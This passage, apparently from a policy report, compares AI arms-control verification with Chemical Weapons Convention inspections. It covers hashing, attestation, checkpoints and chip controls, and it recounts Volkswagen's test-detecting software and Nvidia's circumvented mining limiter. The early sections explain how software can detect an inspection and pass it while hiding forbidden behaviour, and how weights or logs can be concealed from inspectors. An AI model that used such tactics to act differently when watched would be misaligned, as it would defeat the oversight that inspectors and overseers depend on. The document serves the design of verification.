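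The test proved that a Mk 41 could launch a Tomahawk from land, but not that the launchers in Romania could. The Pentagon might have given the California launcher equipment that the others lacked, and a spokesperson told Jane's that the two systems were not the same. The United States could have opened the tubes in Romania to show that they held no Tomahawks, and pointed out where equipment was missing. That would have been good evidence of the launchers' condition that day, but not of what the Americans would install later. A full review of the software would probably have taught Russian officers a good deal about how the missile defenses worked.

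Accounts differ on whether Russia could have inspected the site. The War Zone's *Let's Talk About the Post-INF Treaty U.S. Test* says that the Pentagon invited Russia to look and that Russia apparently never accepted. Watching America's *The Spanish Leak* (2022), a translated commentary, says that the United States had refused Russian inspections. The Independent reported that in early 2022 a leaked American document contained an offer to discuss how to confirm that there were no Tomahawks at either site, in return for similar access to two Russian missile bases. The Washington Times (2022) reported that the Pentagon appeared to confirm that the document was genuine.

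The offer would have let inspectors check for cruise missiles by looking into the tubes, without needing to know what the fire control computer's software could do. Regular visits would still have been necessary because a crew could load a missile after the inspectors left, although the missile would first have to reach the base. Russia invaded Ukraine later that month, and the two governments never tried the idea. It might not have satisfied Putin anyway. The Federation of American Scientists suspected that he mainly objected to having American missile defenses in Europe at all.

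### Software that recognizes a test

A violator can pass inspections without changing any software between them if the software can detect an inspection. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles with such software in the United States, starting with the 2009 model year. The software detected emissions tests and fully turned on the pollution controls only during them. The cars met the standard in the laboratory, but on the road some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

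In a laboratory test, a car's wheels turn on rollers while nobody touches the steering wheel. Prosecutors alleged that Volkswagen exploited this in 2014 by changing the software in cars it had already sold. According to The Truth About Cars' *Indictment* (2016), the company offered customers the update as a repair, but its real purpose was to use the angle of the steering wheel to detect tests more accurately.

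The fraud came to light because emissions measured on the road did not match those measured in the laboratory. Electronic Design's *EPA alleges carmaker used software to circumvent emissions testing* credits the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, with first noticing the mismatch. A week after accusing Volkswagen in September 2015, the EPA announced that it would screen for such software in future. The company later agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*.

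Comparing the cars' behavior inside and outside the test worked without anyone having to understand the program, because the cars broke the rule every day on public roads, where anyone with the right instruments could measure them. The same comparison would not detect a weapon that uses a forbidden function only in wartime, because in peacetime the weapon would comply both in the test and outside it.

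### How long a software limit lasted

Governments might hope that manufacturers could build use restrictions into their products. Nvidia, the chip designer, tried something similar in 2021 for commercial reasons. Its graphics cards were scarce, partly because people were buying them to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency that computer owners could then earn by performing large numbers of calculations. *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling 2021) announced that the software for a new card, the RTX 3060, would detect Ethereum mining and roughly halve its efficiency. It also said that Nvidia would sell miners a separate product that could not display graphics.

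Nvidia's GeForce RTX 3060 went on sale on February 25, 2021, with a limit on Ethereum mining. The limit held for less than a month before Nvidia accidentally released software without the full restriction, according to Smith's *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle* (2021). Cards shipped from mid-May were changed to reject the faulty version, but Nvidia could not do the same for cards it had already sold. About a year later, The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022) reported a mining software company's claim that it could fully remove the limit on some cards. Later in 2022, after Ethereum had stopped using mining, Nvidia's own new software dropped the limit altogether, according to *Latest NVIDIA Drivers Remove LHR Limiter From GPUs*.

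Inconveniencing miners for a year may have been worth the effort for Nvidia. An arms agreement would need a limit that lasted as long as the agreement and could withstand governments with far more money and patience than cryptocurrency miners. It would also depend on the manufacturer not making a mistake or changing its mind, and the manufacturer might be based in one of the countries under inspection.

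### Why reading the code does not settle the matter

Full access to software does not guarantee that an inspector can work out what it will do. In the early 1950s, the American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no general procedure can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it has a given behavioral property. Rice's theorem applies to any property of a program's behavior that some programs have and others lack, such as whether the program ever sends a command to fire a missile.

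The proof builds on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program will ever finish running. Suppose an inspector had a perfect tool for determining whether a program ever gives the command to fire. Someone could take any program that contains no such command, add one after its last step, and run the tool on the result. The combined program fires only if the original program finishes, so the tool would show whether any given program finishes. Turing proved that this is impossible, so no such tool can exist.

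The theorem rules out a single method that works for every program, but engineers do prove things about particular programs, especially short and carefully written ones. The theorem also assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, so in principle someone could check them all, although even one kilobyte of memory has about 10^2466 states. An agreement could also place the burden on the owner by treating any software that inspectors cannot analyze as a violation.

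Mittelsteadt proposes reducing how much code inspectors have to understand. To check that AI cannot fire a drone's weapons, they would examine only the weapons system and a "checkpoint", a short program through which every command to that system must pass. They would leave the rest of the drone sealed and assume that it contains AI. The drone passes if an order to fire can come only from a human operator, through parts that the inspectors have examined, and fails if one could come from the sealed part. Mittelsteadt concedes that many existing systems are too interconnected to divide, and that opening up part of a weapon could help hackers.

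The inspectors would still need to know that nobody had changed the code since they read it. For this, Mittelsteadt suggests a cryptographic hash, a mathematical function that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters that works like a fingerprint. SHA-256, a common one, reduces the 39,808 words of the Book of Genesis to 64 characters. The same file always produces the same string, and even a small change to the file produces a very different one. In practice, nobody can find another file that matches the string or reconstruct the original from it, so an inspector can keep the string without learning any secrets.

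A matching fingerprint proves that a file is unchanged, not that it is harmless. Volkswagen's original emissions-cheating software would have matched its own fingerprint at every inspection. An unchanged program can also do something new if it receives a new command. The machine might not even be running the matching file, since the owner could keep a clean copy to show inspectors. Attestation in AI chips is supposed to solve this problem. A mismatch does not prove cheating either, because a routine security fix changes the fingerprint just as a forbidden function would. Inspectors would have to review every update or accept some on trust.

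### Four ways around the problem

Lamberth and Scharre suggest four responses, the first of which is to strengthen inspections. Devices on a weapon could monitor its software continuously and alert inspectors to any change. Mittelsteadt describes two possible versions, one that regularly broadcasts the software's fingerprint and one that looks for unusual patterns in the faint radiation a computer gives off as it runs. Either would require a military to accept a foreign monitoring device in its weapons. Lamberth and Scharre also warn that if a country made an innocent improvement to its software on the eve of a conflict, the alert could convince its rivals that it was breaking the agreement.

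Engineers could fix the permitted function in hardware, using memory that nobody can rewrite or a chip that does only one job. The owner would then have to replace the chip to change the function, which would lengthen the conversion time, but would also have to replace it to correct an error. Inspectors would still need to confirm that the weapon contained the approved chip.

A second approach is to ignore the software and limit physical features such as size, weight or payload, much as Cold War treaties limited missiles whatever they carried. Governments worried about swarms of small drones that hunt people could ban all armed small drones, including those that a person steers, but armies would then lose many weapons that nobody had objected to. Mittelsteadt suggests a narrower physical check, looking for AI chips in the parts of a weapon that AI must not control. But ordinary processors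 can also run AI, though more slowly, and they may be fast enough for a small drone.

Rules could also cover behavior that other countries can observe. Navies might agree on how close an uncrewed ship may come to another vessel, and any captain nearby could tell whether it kept its distance, whatever program was steering it. Such rules would not address behavior that outsiders never see, such as the role of AI in a nuclear command system. A software update could change the ship's behavior overnight, so even a year of compliance would be only modest evidence that the ship would comply the next day.

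The last suggestion is to control computing hardware. Training the most capable models takes thousands of specialized chips, so a control could work even if a violator obtained some of them. But the computing needed for a given result tends to fall. Lamberth and Scharre cite a finding that it halved every nine months between 2012 and 2021 for one standard test of image recognition. At that rate, a task that once took 16,000 chips would take 1,000 three years later. Running a finished model also takes far less computing than training it, so chip controls are most useful before a model exists and much less useful once somebody has copied its weights.

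## How chemical weapons inspectors check a ban and permitted uses

A chemical factory, like a missile launcher or a data center, can switch from lawful to unlawful work without looking any different from outside. But chemicals have weight and leave traces, and inspectors have used both facts since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in April 1997. The treaty contains both a ban and a use restriction, and one body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, checks compliance with both. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that the OPCW's founders modeled it on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

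### What the treaty forbids

Article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention bans the treaty's 193 members from developing, producing, acquiring, stockpiling, transferring or using chemical weapons, and requires them to destroy any they already have. Defining a chemical weapon is difficult. Chlorine killed soldiers in 1915 and disinfects drinking water today, so a simple list of banned substances would have to either leave out chlorine or prohibit its use in water treatment.

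Article II, in the text published by the OPCW, deals with this by referring to purpose. Every toxic chemical is a weapon, as is every ingredient for making one, "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". This is known as the general purpose criterion. The exception applies only if the types and quantities of the chemical also fit the purpose. The permitted purposes are:

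- industry, farming, research, medicine and other peaceful activities;
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons;
- military uses that do not rely on poisoning people, such as toxic rocket fuel;
- law enforcement, including domestic riot control.

The condition about types and quantities lets inspectors check whether a government's stated purpose fits the chemicals it holds. For example, they can ask why a laboratory that tests gas masks needs 50 tonnes of nerve agent when 50 grams would do. Inspectors cannot observe intentions, so a government can still lie by claiming a purpose that fits the amount it holds.

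The same liquid can therefore stop being a weapon without any chemical change. In its annual report for 2024, the OPCW (2025) records that countries withdrew 2.9 tonnes of highly toxic chemicals from their weapons stockpiles for permitted purposes.

The criterion also covers poisons that the negotiators never listed. In February 2026 five European governments said they had concluded from their investigations that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned with epibatidine, a frog toxin that chemists had once studied as a possible painkiller. According to OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), any toxic chemical used to kill or harm people through its toxicity is a chemical weapon, whether it comes from an animal or a laboratory.

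Article II also counts as chemical weapons any munitions specifically designed to cause harm by releasing toxic chemicals, along with equipment specifically designed for using those munitions. An inspector who finds a shell built to spread nerve agent therefore does not have to establish what the owner meant to do with it. In practice, the treaty bans such shells and restricts the use of most of the chemicals that could go into them.

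### Destroying the stockpiles

Declared weapons were the simplest thing to verify, though destroying them took 26 years. Eight countries declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons, plus 417,833 unfilled munitions, devices and pieces of specialized equipment. One of the eight asked the OPCW to keep its name secret, and the annual report still calls it "a State Party". The work went through four stages:

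1. **Declaration.** Each country stated what it had and where. India's National Authority for the CWC's *Information About the Convention* gives the deadline as 30 days after the treaty takes effect for the country.
2. **Inventory.** Inspectors went to the stores, compared the munitions and containers with the declaration, and used seals and other devices to reveal any later removal.
3. **Destruction.** Inspectors stayed at the destruction plants while they were running. They watched the weapons go in, checked quantities and took samples to confirm that the contents matched the declaration.
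4. **Closure.** The OPCW compared the total destroyed with the total declared, and stopped monitoring a store once it was empty.

When inspectors stay on site, an owner cannot wait for them to leave before breaking the rules, as one could with occasional visits. This was affordable because there were few destruction plants and each had a limited amount of work to do. Keeping a permanent team at every chemical factory in the world would cost far more.

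On July 7, 2023, the OPCW confirmed that the United States, the last country with a declared stockpile, had finished destroying it, according to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), a background paper for a UN conference. Inspectors made their last visit to check the disposal of leftover weapon parts at the Blue Grass site in Kentucky in October 2025, and Japan is still destroying weapons it abandoned in China during the Second World War.

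For these stockpiles, inspectors mostly had to compare two numbers and rarely had to judge what anything was for. But the country under inspection supplied the first number. In August 2026, three years after the declared stockpiles were gone, OPCW teams verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs that Syria's former government had never declared, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

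Chemical weapons factories raised a question closer to the one about software, because a country could ask to convert a factory instead of demolishing it. Fourteen countries declared 97 factories, destroyed 74 and converted 23. The treaty requires that a converted factory be no easier to turn back into a weapons plant than an ordinary chemical factory. The OPCW still inspects converted plants, and it visited two in Libya in 2024 and had visited one in Russia and one in Iraq by March 2026, under rules for plants converted more than ten years earlier. Occasional visits make sense when turning a plant back would require installing new pipes and reactors.

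### Sorting the chemical industry by risk

The use restriction applies mainly to the civilian chemical industry, which is too large to check in full. The treaty therefore sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, according to how useful they are for weapons and how widely industry uses them. A fourth class covers factories that make unlisted organic (carbon-based) chemicals. A company must declare its activity if it exceeds one annual threshold and accept routine inspections if it exceeds another.

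| Class | Examples | Declaration above | Inspection above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: little or no peaceful use | Sarin, sulfur mustard, ricin | Almost any production | Any declared facility |
| Schedule 2: some lawful uses, but not made in large commercial quantities | Thiodiglycol, used in inks | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | Ten times the declaration threshold |
| Schedule 3: made in large commercial quantities | Phosgene, used to make plastics | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
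| Other chemical production facilities | Factories making dyes, solvents or pesticides | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes for a chemical containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

Schedule 1 comes closest to a ban. A country may have small amounts for research, medicine or testing protective equipment, up to one tonne in total. An inspector who found two tonnes could identify a violation without deciding whether the research was genuine.

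The last class is included because of its equipment. A pesticide factory that has never handled a listed chemical may still have reactors that could make one. The threshold is lower for phosphorus, sulfur and fluorine because nerve agents contain phosphorus, some also contain fluorine, and mustard contains sulfur. Factories that make only hydrocarbons or explosives are exempt.

The ban on chemical weapons covers much more than inspectors routinely check. Inspectors use the schedules to decide where to look, but the schedules do not define a chemical weapon. Chlorine, for example, is not on any schedule and is not an organic chemical, so a plant that makes only chlorine gets no routine inspections, even though chlorine becomes a chemical weapon as soon as someone intends to gas people with it.

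Governments collect the information for the declarations. The CWC UK National Authority contacts about 350 organizations a year and can require companies and universities to provide data and admit inspectors, according to its *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. Anyone in Britain who wants to make, possess or use the most toxic chemicals also needs a license. Of the 102 countries that sent the OPCW declarations of past activities in 2024, 26 missed the deadline.

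### How inspectors choose a site and what they do there

The OPCW chooses which Schedule 2 sites to inspect largely by risk, considering the chemical, the equipment and the results of earlier visits. It chooses Schedule 3 sites and other production facilities by weighted random selection. A factory that falls into more than one class counts as inspected once it has been inspected under one of them, so it should be selected less often.

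The treaty also limits how many inspections a country must accept each year. For Schedule 3 sites and other production facilities combined, the limit is three inspections plus 5 percent of the number of declared sites, or 20, whichever is lower. A country with 1,000 such sites would have a limit of 20, so its average site would be inspected at most once every 50 years.

A Schedule 2 site gets at least 48 hours' notice of an inspection, which can last up to four days. Sites in the two lower-risk classes get at least five days' notice, and their inspections can last up to 24 hours unless both sides agree to an extension.

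The visit begins with a briefing of no more than three hours, in which the staff explain what the plant makes, how it is laid out and which areas are dangerous. The inspectors then walk through the plant, usually following the material from the delivery bay through the reactors to the storage tanks and the waste treatment. They look for equipment that does not match the staff's account. Unusually corrosion-resistant reactors or heavy air filtration may have a good explanation, but the inspectors will ask for it, and they can question both a manager and the person who operates the machine.

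Inspectors also compare the production, purchase and sales records with what is on the site. Suppose a factory starts the year with 20 tonnes of a chemical, makes 300, sells 250 and uses 40 in other products. It should have 30 tonnes left. If inspectors find only 22, they need an explanation for the missing 8. At Schedule 3 sites, inspectors need the host's agreement to see the records.

After the inspection, the team goes over its preliminary findings with the hosts. The inspectors have checked whether the site's layout, paperwork and contents are consistent with its declared purpose, and have looked for signs of listed chemicals that should not be there. Finding no problems does not prove that the owner has peaceful intentions.

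### Testing a sample without learning the recipe

Chemical analysis can test for an undeclared chemical directly, but it could also reveal a company's trade secrets. A sample from a reactor may contain an unpatented drug, or an impurity that shows how the company makes a product. The OPCW's method limits what its inspectors learn.

Site staff normally take the sample while the inspectors watch, and the company can keep part of it for its own tests. The inspectors put their part through a gas chromatograph, which separates the ingredients, and then a mass spectrometer, which breaks up the molecules and records the masses of the fragments. Each chemical produces a characteristic pattern of fragments, which software compares with a library of chemicals relevant to the treaty.

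In open mode, the analyst can see everything in the sample. In confidential mode, often called blinded mode, the software reports only matches to the library. If a sample contains nine trade secrets and no chemical from the library, the inspectors learn only that there was no match.

Because of this protection, a poison that is not in the library will not show up, even though the general purpose criterion covers it. Somebody has to keep adding new agents to the library, and a government that has one has good reason not to help. False matches are also harder to recognize because the analyst cannot see the rest of the data.

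Something similar would be useful in a data center, where inspectors might want to know only whether a forbidden model was running. But sulfur mustard produces the same pattern whoever makes it, while a developer can completely change a model's cryptographic fingerprint by altering its weights slightly, with almost no effect on what the model does.

Inspectors seldom use chemical analysis at industrial sites, despite its advantages. According to the OPCW, 6 of the 200 industry inspections in 2024 involved sampling, compared with 11 of 241 in 2015 and none in 2021 and 2022. The great majority of inspections rely on documents, conversations and careful visual checks.

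### What 200 inspections found

The OPCW has to spread its inspectors thinly, as its 2024 figures show. Dividing the number of sites by the number of inspections that year gives the average number of years between visits to a site, assuming both numbers stay the same.

| Class | Sites open to inspection | Inspections in 2024 | Average time between visits | Inspector-days per inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
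| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 2.5 years | 21 |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 42 | 5.5 years | 18 |
| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 | 37 years | 10 |
| Other production facilities | 4,441 | 137 | 32 years | 8 |
| All classes | 5,072 | 200 | 25 years | 11 |

The planned increase in inspections would not shorten the time between visits much. The OPCW again made 200 inspections in 2025 and plans 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027. Even at the 2027 rate, visits would be 21 years apart on average. The OPCW has warned that it may not complete the 2026 program because of worsening security, higher travel costs and restrictions in several countries.

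If a factory in the largest class spent a whole year making something forbidden, the chance of a routine inspection during that year would be about 3 percent. If it did so for a month, the chance of an inspection during that month would be about 0.25 percent. Random inspections this rare are unlikely to deter a determined government by themselves, but they make it awkward to use a declared factory for this, since the owner must keep the books and the building ready to pass an inspection at any time.

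The inspections in 2024 mostly turned up paperwork problems. None left the OPCW with what it calls an "uncertainty" about compliance. Eleven raised issues that needed further attention, and in 108 the inspectors recommended that the country add information to its declaration. Because of errors in declarations, three teams arrived at factories that were not subject to inspection. These results could mean that almost everyone was complying, or that an eight-hour tour of a large factory, with no sampling, would seldom reveal a careful violator.

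Countries declare their imports and exports of Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemicals, so the OPCW can compare the seller's report with the buyer's. For 2023, 567 of the 807 transfers above the declaration threshold, or 70 percent, showed discrepancies. Most probably have innocent causes. A shipment that leaves in December and arrives in January may appear under different years, and two customs services may classify the same mixture differently. But with so many mismatches, a real diversion could attract little attention. Schedule 1 trade is far easier to follow, since there were only 29 transfers and both sides had reported 28 of them.

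### From ink ingredient to mustard gas

Thiodiglycol shows the inspection system's strengths and weaknesses. It is used in inks and textile dyeing, but a single reaction turns it into sulfur mustard, which blisters the skin and lungs. Iraq imported it for its mustard program in the 1980s, and in 2005 a Dutch court convicted a businessman of complicity in war crimes for supplying it.

A factory that makes 500 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year is a Schedule 2 producer well above the 10-tonne threshold, so it must declare its output and can expect inspectors every five or six years. The inspectors would see raw materials, reactors, storage tanks and invoices, all lawful, and they would see the same things if one of the factory's customers were buying for a weapons program.

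One customer is an ink company that buys 40 tonnes of thiodiglycol. It also has to declare, because the Schedule 2 thresholds cover consumption as well as production. If its ink is 5 percent thiodiglycol, 40 tonnes should have gone into 800 tonnes of ink. If it has made only 200 tonnes of ink, it has used 10 tonnes of thiodiglycol and must explain where the other 30 are. This is a good way to test purpose without judging anyone's intentions, but it is easy to avoid. Forty small companies that each bought 900 kilograms would have 36 tonnes among them and would not have to declare any of it.

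Measurements can be imprecise even when nobody falsifies them. If the factory can account for its output only to within 1 percent, 5 tonnes a year could disappear unnoticed. An American 155-millimeter mustard shell held about 5 kilograms of agent, so 5 tonnes of mustard would fill roughly 1,000 shells.

The legal question is much simpler once thiodiglycol has been turned into mustard, because mustard is in Schedule 1 and can lawfully be made only at a few small declared facilities. Making it also requires corrosion-resistant equipment, protection for workers and a way to handle toxic waste. An inspector on site would have little trouble recognizing a violation, but routine inspections cover only declared sites, and an illegal plant would not be declared. Finding one would take intelligence or an informant, perhaps followed by a challenge inspection, which any member state can request but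 none ever has.

A sample might not settle the matter either, because mustard breaks down in water to form thiodiglycol, which is also used in ink. Traces of it mean very little in an ink factory but would be suspicious in the drains of an army base, and inspectors there would look for other breakdown products that have no connection with ink.

Once mustard agent is in shells designed for it, its purpose is no longer in dispute. The closer a chemical gets to being a weapon, the easier it is to recognize as one, but the less likely it is to be at a site that routine inspections cover.

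### What chemistry offers that software does not

The whole system depends on chemicals having mass. A tonne of thiodiglycol sold to one buyer is no longer available to another, so the recorded quantities have to add up, and moving and storing 40 tonnes takes trucks and tanks. Copying AI weights leaves the original in place, so it creates no discrepancy in the records. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a drive the size of a matchbox.

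Chemicals also leave residue on pipes, in soil and in drains, and it sometimes remains long after the work has stopped. In August 2025, OPCW experts took a sample at an undeclared site in Syria, eight months after the fall of the government that had run the weapons program. The sample contained a chemical warfare agent and its breakdown products. A computer may keep logs of what it has run, but its owner can often edit or erase them, and inspectors cannot take a physical sample from a chip to learn what it computed last year.

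Equipment is a less reliable sign of weapons production, since many chemical plants are built to make several products. Even so, handling nerve agent safely takes precautions that most products do not need, and a shell designed to spread it has no civilian version. AI chips have no comparable physical features that would help inspectors tell a banned use from a permitted one.

These differences explain why OPCW inspectors can still learn something after giving five days' notice. To hide a violation, a weapons plant's owner would have to move the stock, clean or replace the equipment, dispose of the waste and make the records agree, and could easily miss something. A data center operator would need only hours to hide evidence of a violation.

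## Exceptions, disputes and violations under the chemical weapons ban

The Chemical Weapons Convention has been in force for nearly thirty years, long enough to show where its rules fail. Some disputes concern permitted uses: tear gas for police, drugs that can knock people out, and nerve agent for research. Others concern governments that violated the core ban by hiding weapons or using them.

### Tear gas on the battlefield

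Police may use tear gas against rioters, but armies may not use it as a method of warfare. The same grenade can be used for either purpose, so a chemical test cannot show whether anyone broke the rule. Governments must declare which riot control agents they hold but not the quantities, and inspectors do not count the stocks. The treaty also does not define "method of warfare". A 1975 executive order still allows US forces to use tear gas in war for some defensive purposes, such as controlling rioting prisoners or rescuing aircrew.

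The best-documented recent cases come from Ukraine. According to Ukrainian investigators, a drone dropped a Russian-made gas grenade on a border guard post near Illinka on September 20, 2024. Fifty-nine days later, the OPCW (2024) reported that two laboratories had separately found the tear gas CS in the grenade and in the soil beside it. In February 2025, the OPCW (2025) reported CS in all the grenades it had received from later incidents. Arms Control Today's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine* counts three of these incidents, all in October 2024.

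A third report, the OPCW's *Report of the Technical Assistance Visit* (2025), describes how OPCW experts examined an attack on February 28, 2025, using samples they had not collected. Ukrainian investigators filmed themselves gathering seven items, including two grenades and the remains of a drone. The OPCW team checked the seals, interviewed six people without Ukrainian officials in the room, and compared their accounts with the timestamps on videos and phone messages. The laboratories found CS or related compounds in both grenades and in the soil and plants where the grenades had landed. Soil from about 15 meters away contained only very low levels of CS.

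None of this established who had dropped the grenades. *Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine Tests Global Norms to Breaking Point*, from the British think tank RUSI, pointed out that the first report did not decide whether CS had been used as a weapon or name a culprit. Ukraine sent the treaty's members its own investigation of the Illinka attack in November 2026, 26 months after the attack. According to Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026), it was the first investigation to link CS to the Russian military, and it relied partly on a video from a pro-Russian Telegram channel. *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that Russia's envoy called the Telegram post a fabrication.

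The OPCW found that Ukraine's handling of the evidence met its standards, but it did not assign blame. On November 19, Ukrainian prosecutors named a Russian colonel, Petr Popov, as a suspect, alleging that troops acting on his orders dropped at least seven such grenades, according to Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine Has Evidence of Russian Tear Gas Attacks. What Happens Next?* (2026). Six days later, 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop. A Reuters report, Dunya News' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* (2026), says Ukraine has recorded more than 14,000 cases since 2022, while the three OPCW reports cover five cases. Russia denies using illegal munitions and accuses Ukraine of doing so.

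The exception for policing explains little of the delay. CS gas has no riot-control use in a front-line trench, so its purpose was hardly in doubt once it turned up there. Investigators had more trouble proving who used it. The exception probably matters more before an attack, because a government can openly make and store CS grenades for its police.

### The Moscow theater siege

In October 2002, about 40 Chechen militants seized a Moscow theater with more than 800 people inside. Russian forces pumped in an aerosol that put captors and hostages to sleep, then stormed the building. About 130 hostages died, nearly all from the effects of the drug. Russia's health minister said the drug was based on fentanyl, a powerful opioid anesthetic, but did not give the exact formula. Ten years later, James Riches and colleagues at Porton Down, a British defense laboratory, published an analysis of survivors'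 clothing and urine that identified two related drugs, carfentanil and remifentanil.

Russia regarded the operation as law enforcement, which the treaty permits but does not define. Doctors and veterinarians use such drugs lawfully, and the treaty's schedules do not list them. Because their effects last longer than those of tear gas, it was also unclear whether they had to be declared as riot control agents. A government could develop an aerosol weapon and describe it as police equipment. The police also could not control the dose, since hostages near a vent would breathe in more than those farther away, and an amount that made one person sleep could kill another.

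After a 19-year argument, the treaty's members decided in December 2021, by a majority vote and over Russia's objections, that using drugs such as fentanyl as aerosols is not a legitimate form of law enforcement. The decision made the rule easier to check because inspectors can now look at a drug's physical form instead of having to establish its purpose. If they found a grenade filled with fentanyl, they would have little reason to ask whether it belonged to soldiers or police. The drugs remain lawful in hospitals, and the decision does not cover other ways of delivering them, such as darts.

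### Nerve agent for research

The treaty limits each country to one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals, which include nerve agents, and sets lower limits for individual sites. A laboratory that makes less than 100 grams of these chemicals a year for research or medicine does not have to declare them or admit inspectors, but this exemption does not cover work on protective equipment.

About 10 milligrams of the nerve agent VX on the skin can kill an adult, so 100 grams is roughly 10,000 lethal doses. That is too little to fill a large artillery shell but far more than an assassin needs. The limits therefore protect much better against chemical warfare than against assassination, and lowering them enough to prevent an assassination would also end the research.

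### Syria's incomplete declaration

Syria joined the treaty in October 2013, two months after a sarin attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta and under threat of Western military strikes. A joint OPCW-UN mission took about a year to eliminate the weapons Syria had declared. By 2014 there were new reports of gas attacks and growing doubts about the declaration.

The OPCW created one team to resolve gaps in Syria's declaration and another to investigate attacks. Trapp, a chemist who advised the treaty's negotiators, explains in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) that both teams depended on the consent of the Syrian government, whose cooperation gradually faded. Trapp adds that the treaty's members never negotiated rules for these teams, which left their findings open to charges of bias. In 2021 the OPCW's head said Syria's declaration "cannot be considered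 accurate and complete", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Accuses Russia of ‘Obstructing’ Syrian Regime’s Accountability*.

Checks on the declaration thus raised a correct suspicion within about a year, but could not confirm it while Bashar al-Assad remained in power. His government fell in December 2024. The new government has arranged 32 visits by inspectors and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents, according to Arms Control Today's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*. Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) notes that the 42 undeclared bombs destroyed in 2026 were the first since 2014. The work may be hard to finish because special missions like those in Syria have usually relied on voluntary contributions, as Trapp notes, and the United States has halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons, as Koblentz (2026) reports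 in *Chemical Security Is National Security*.

Chlorine posed a separate problem because Syria could lawfully keep it for purposes such as water treatment. Even if Syria had declared all its weapons, it would still have had a chemical it could use to attack a town.

Investigators had to reconstruct the attacks from samples, witnesses and weapon remains. A joint UN–OPCW body took nearly seven months to blame the Syrian government for the April 2017 sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun. Russia then vetoed the renewal of that body's mandate. In June 2018 the OPCW's members voted 82 to 24 to let the organization itself identify attackers in Syria. In 2020 its new team held Syrian forces responsible for several attacks in March 2017. This was the first time OPCW staff had formally accused a member of using chemical weapons, according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the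 Chemical Weapons Convention*.

Another finding, on the chlorine attack that killed more than 40 people in Douma in April 2018, took almost five years to reach. The members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021 and restored them in July 2026, as Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026) reports.

### The Novichok poisonings

In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed all the chemical weapons it had declared. Less than six months later, on March 4, 2018, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia in Salisbury, England. Eight days later Britain identified the poison as a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed in secret, and the OPCW confirmed the identification in April. The Skripals survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess,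 died that July after contact with a perfume bottle containing the agent.

Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the Novichok program, disclosed it publicly in 1992, five years before the treaty took effect. Inspectors watched the destruction of declared weapons, but that work did not involve looking for undeclared ones, and the treaty's schedules did not list Novichoks until 2020. Trapp notes that Britain hinted at an undeclared Russian program after the Salisbury attack but never formally raised it as a violation at the OPCW.

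Russia denied responsibility and suggested the agent could have come from other countries, including the Czech Republic. The Czech president then said a laboratory there had made and destroyed a small quantity of a related agent. Such research is lawful, but it allowed Russia to offer another explanation. British police charged men they identified as Russian military intelligence officers.

Alexei Navalny survived a Novichok poisoning in August 2020, years before he died from a different toxin. A German military laboratory identified the type of agent within two weeks, and the OPCW confirmed it in October. The exact chemical was still not on the schedules, although similar ones were. Other countries formally asked Russia for an explanation under a procedure that gives it ten days to answer. In late 2024, RUSI said they had still not received a credible answer.

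| Case | What revealed it | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
| Syria's undeclared weapons | Declaration checks, then a new government's cooperation | About a year to raise doubts, about 12 years to destroy the 42 bombs |
| Sarin at Khan Shaykhun, 2017 | Evidence after use | Nearly seven months to assign blame |
| Chlorine at Douma, 2018 | Evidence after use | Almost five years for the OPCW to assign blame |
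| Novichok in Salisbury, 2018 | An informant in 1992, then evidence after use | Eight days to identify the agent after the attack |
| Tear gas near Illinka, 2024 | Evidence after use | 59 days to confirm CS, 26 months for Ukraine's report assigning blame |

Routine inspections revealed none of these cases because they cover declared sites, and no government had declared the activities involved. The inspections helped indirectly by giving the OPCW's inspectors and laboratories experience that they later used in investigations.

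### The inspection nobody has requested

The treaty's negotiators expected governments to hide things, so they created the challenge inspection. Any member may demand an inspection at any place in another member's territory, declared or not. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop it only by a three-quarters vote, or 31 members, within hours of the request.

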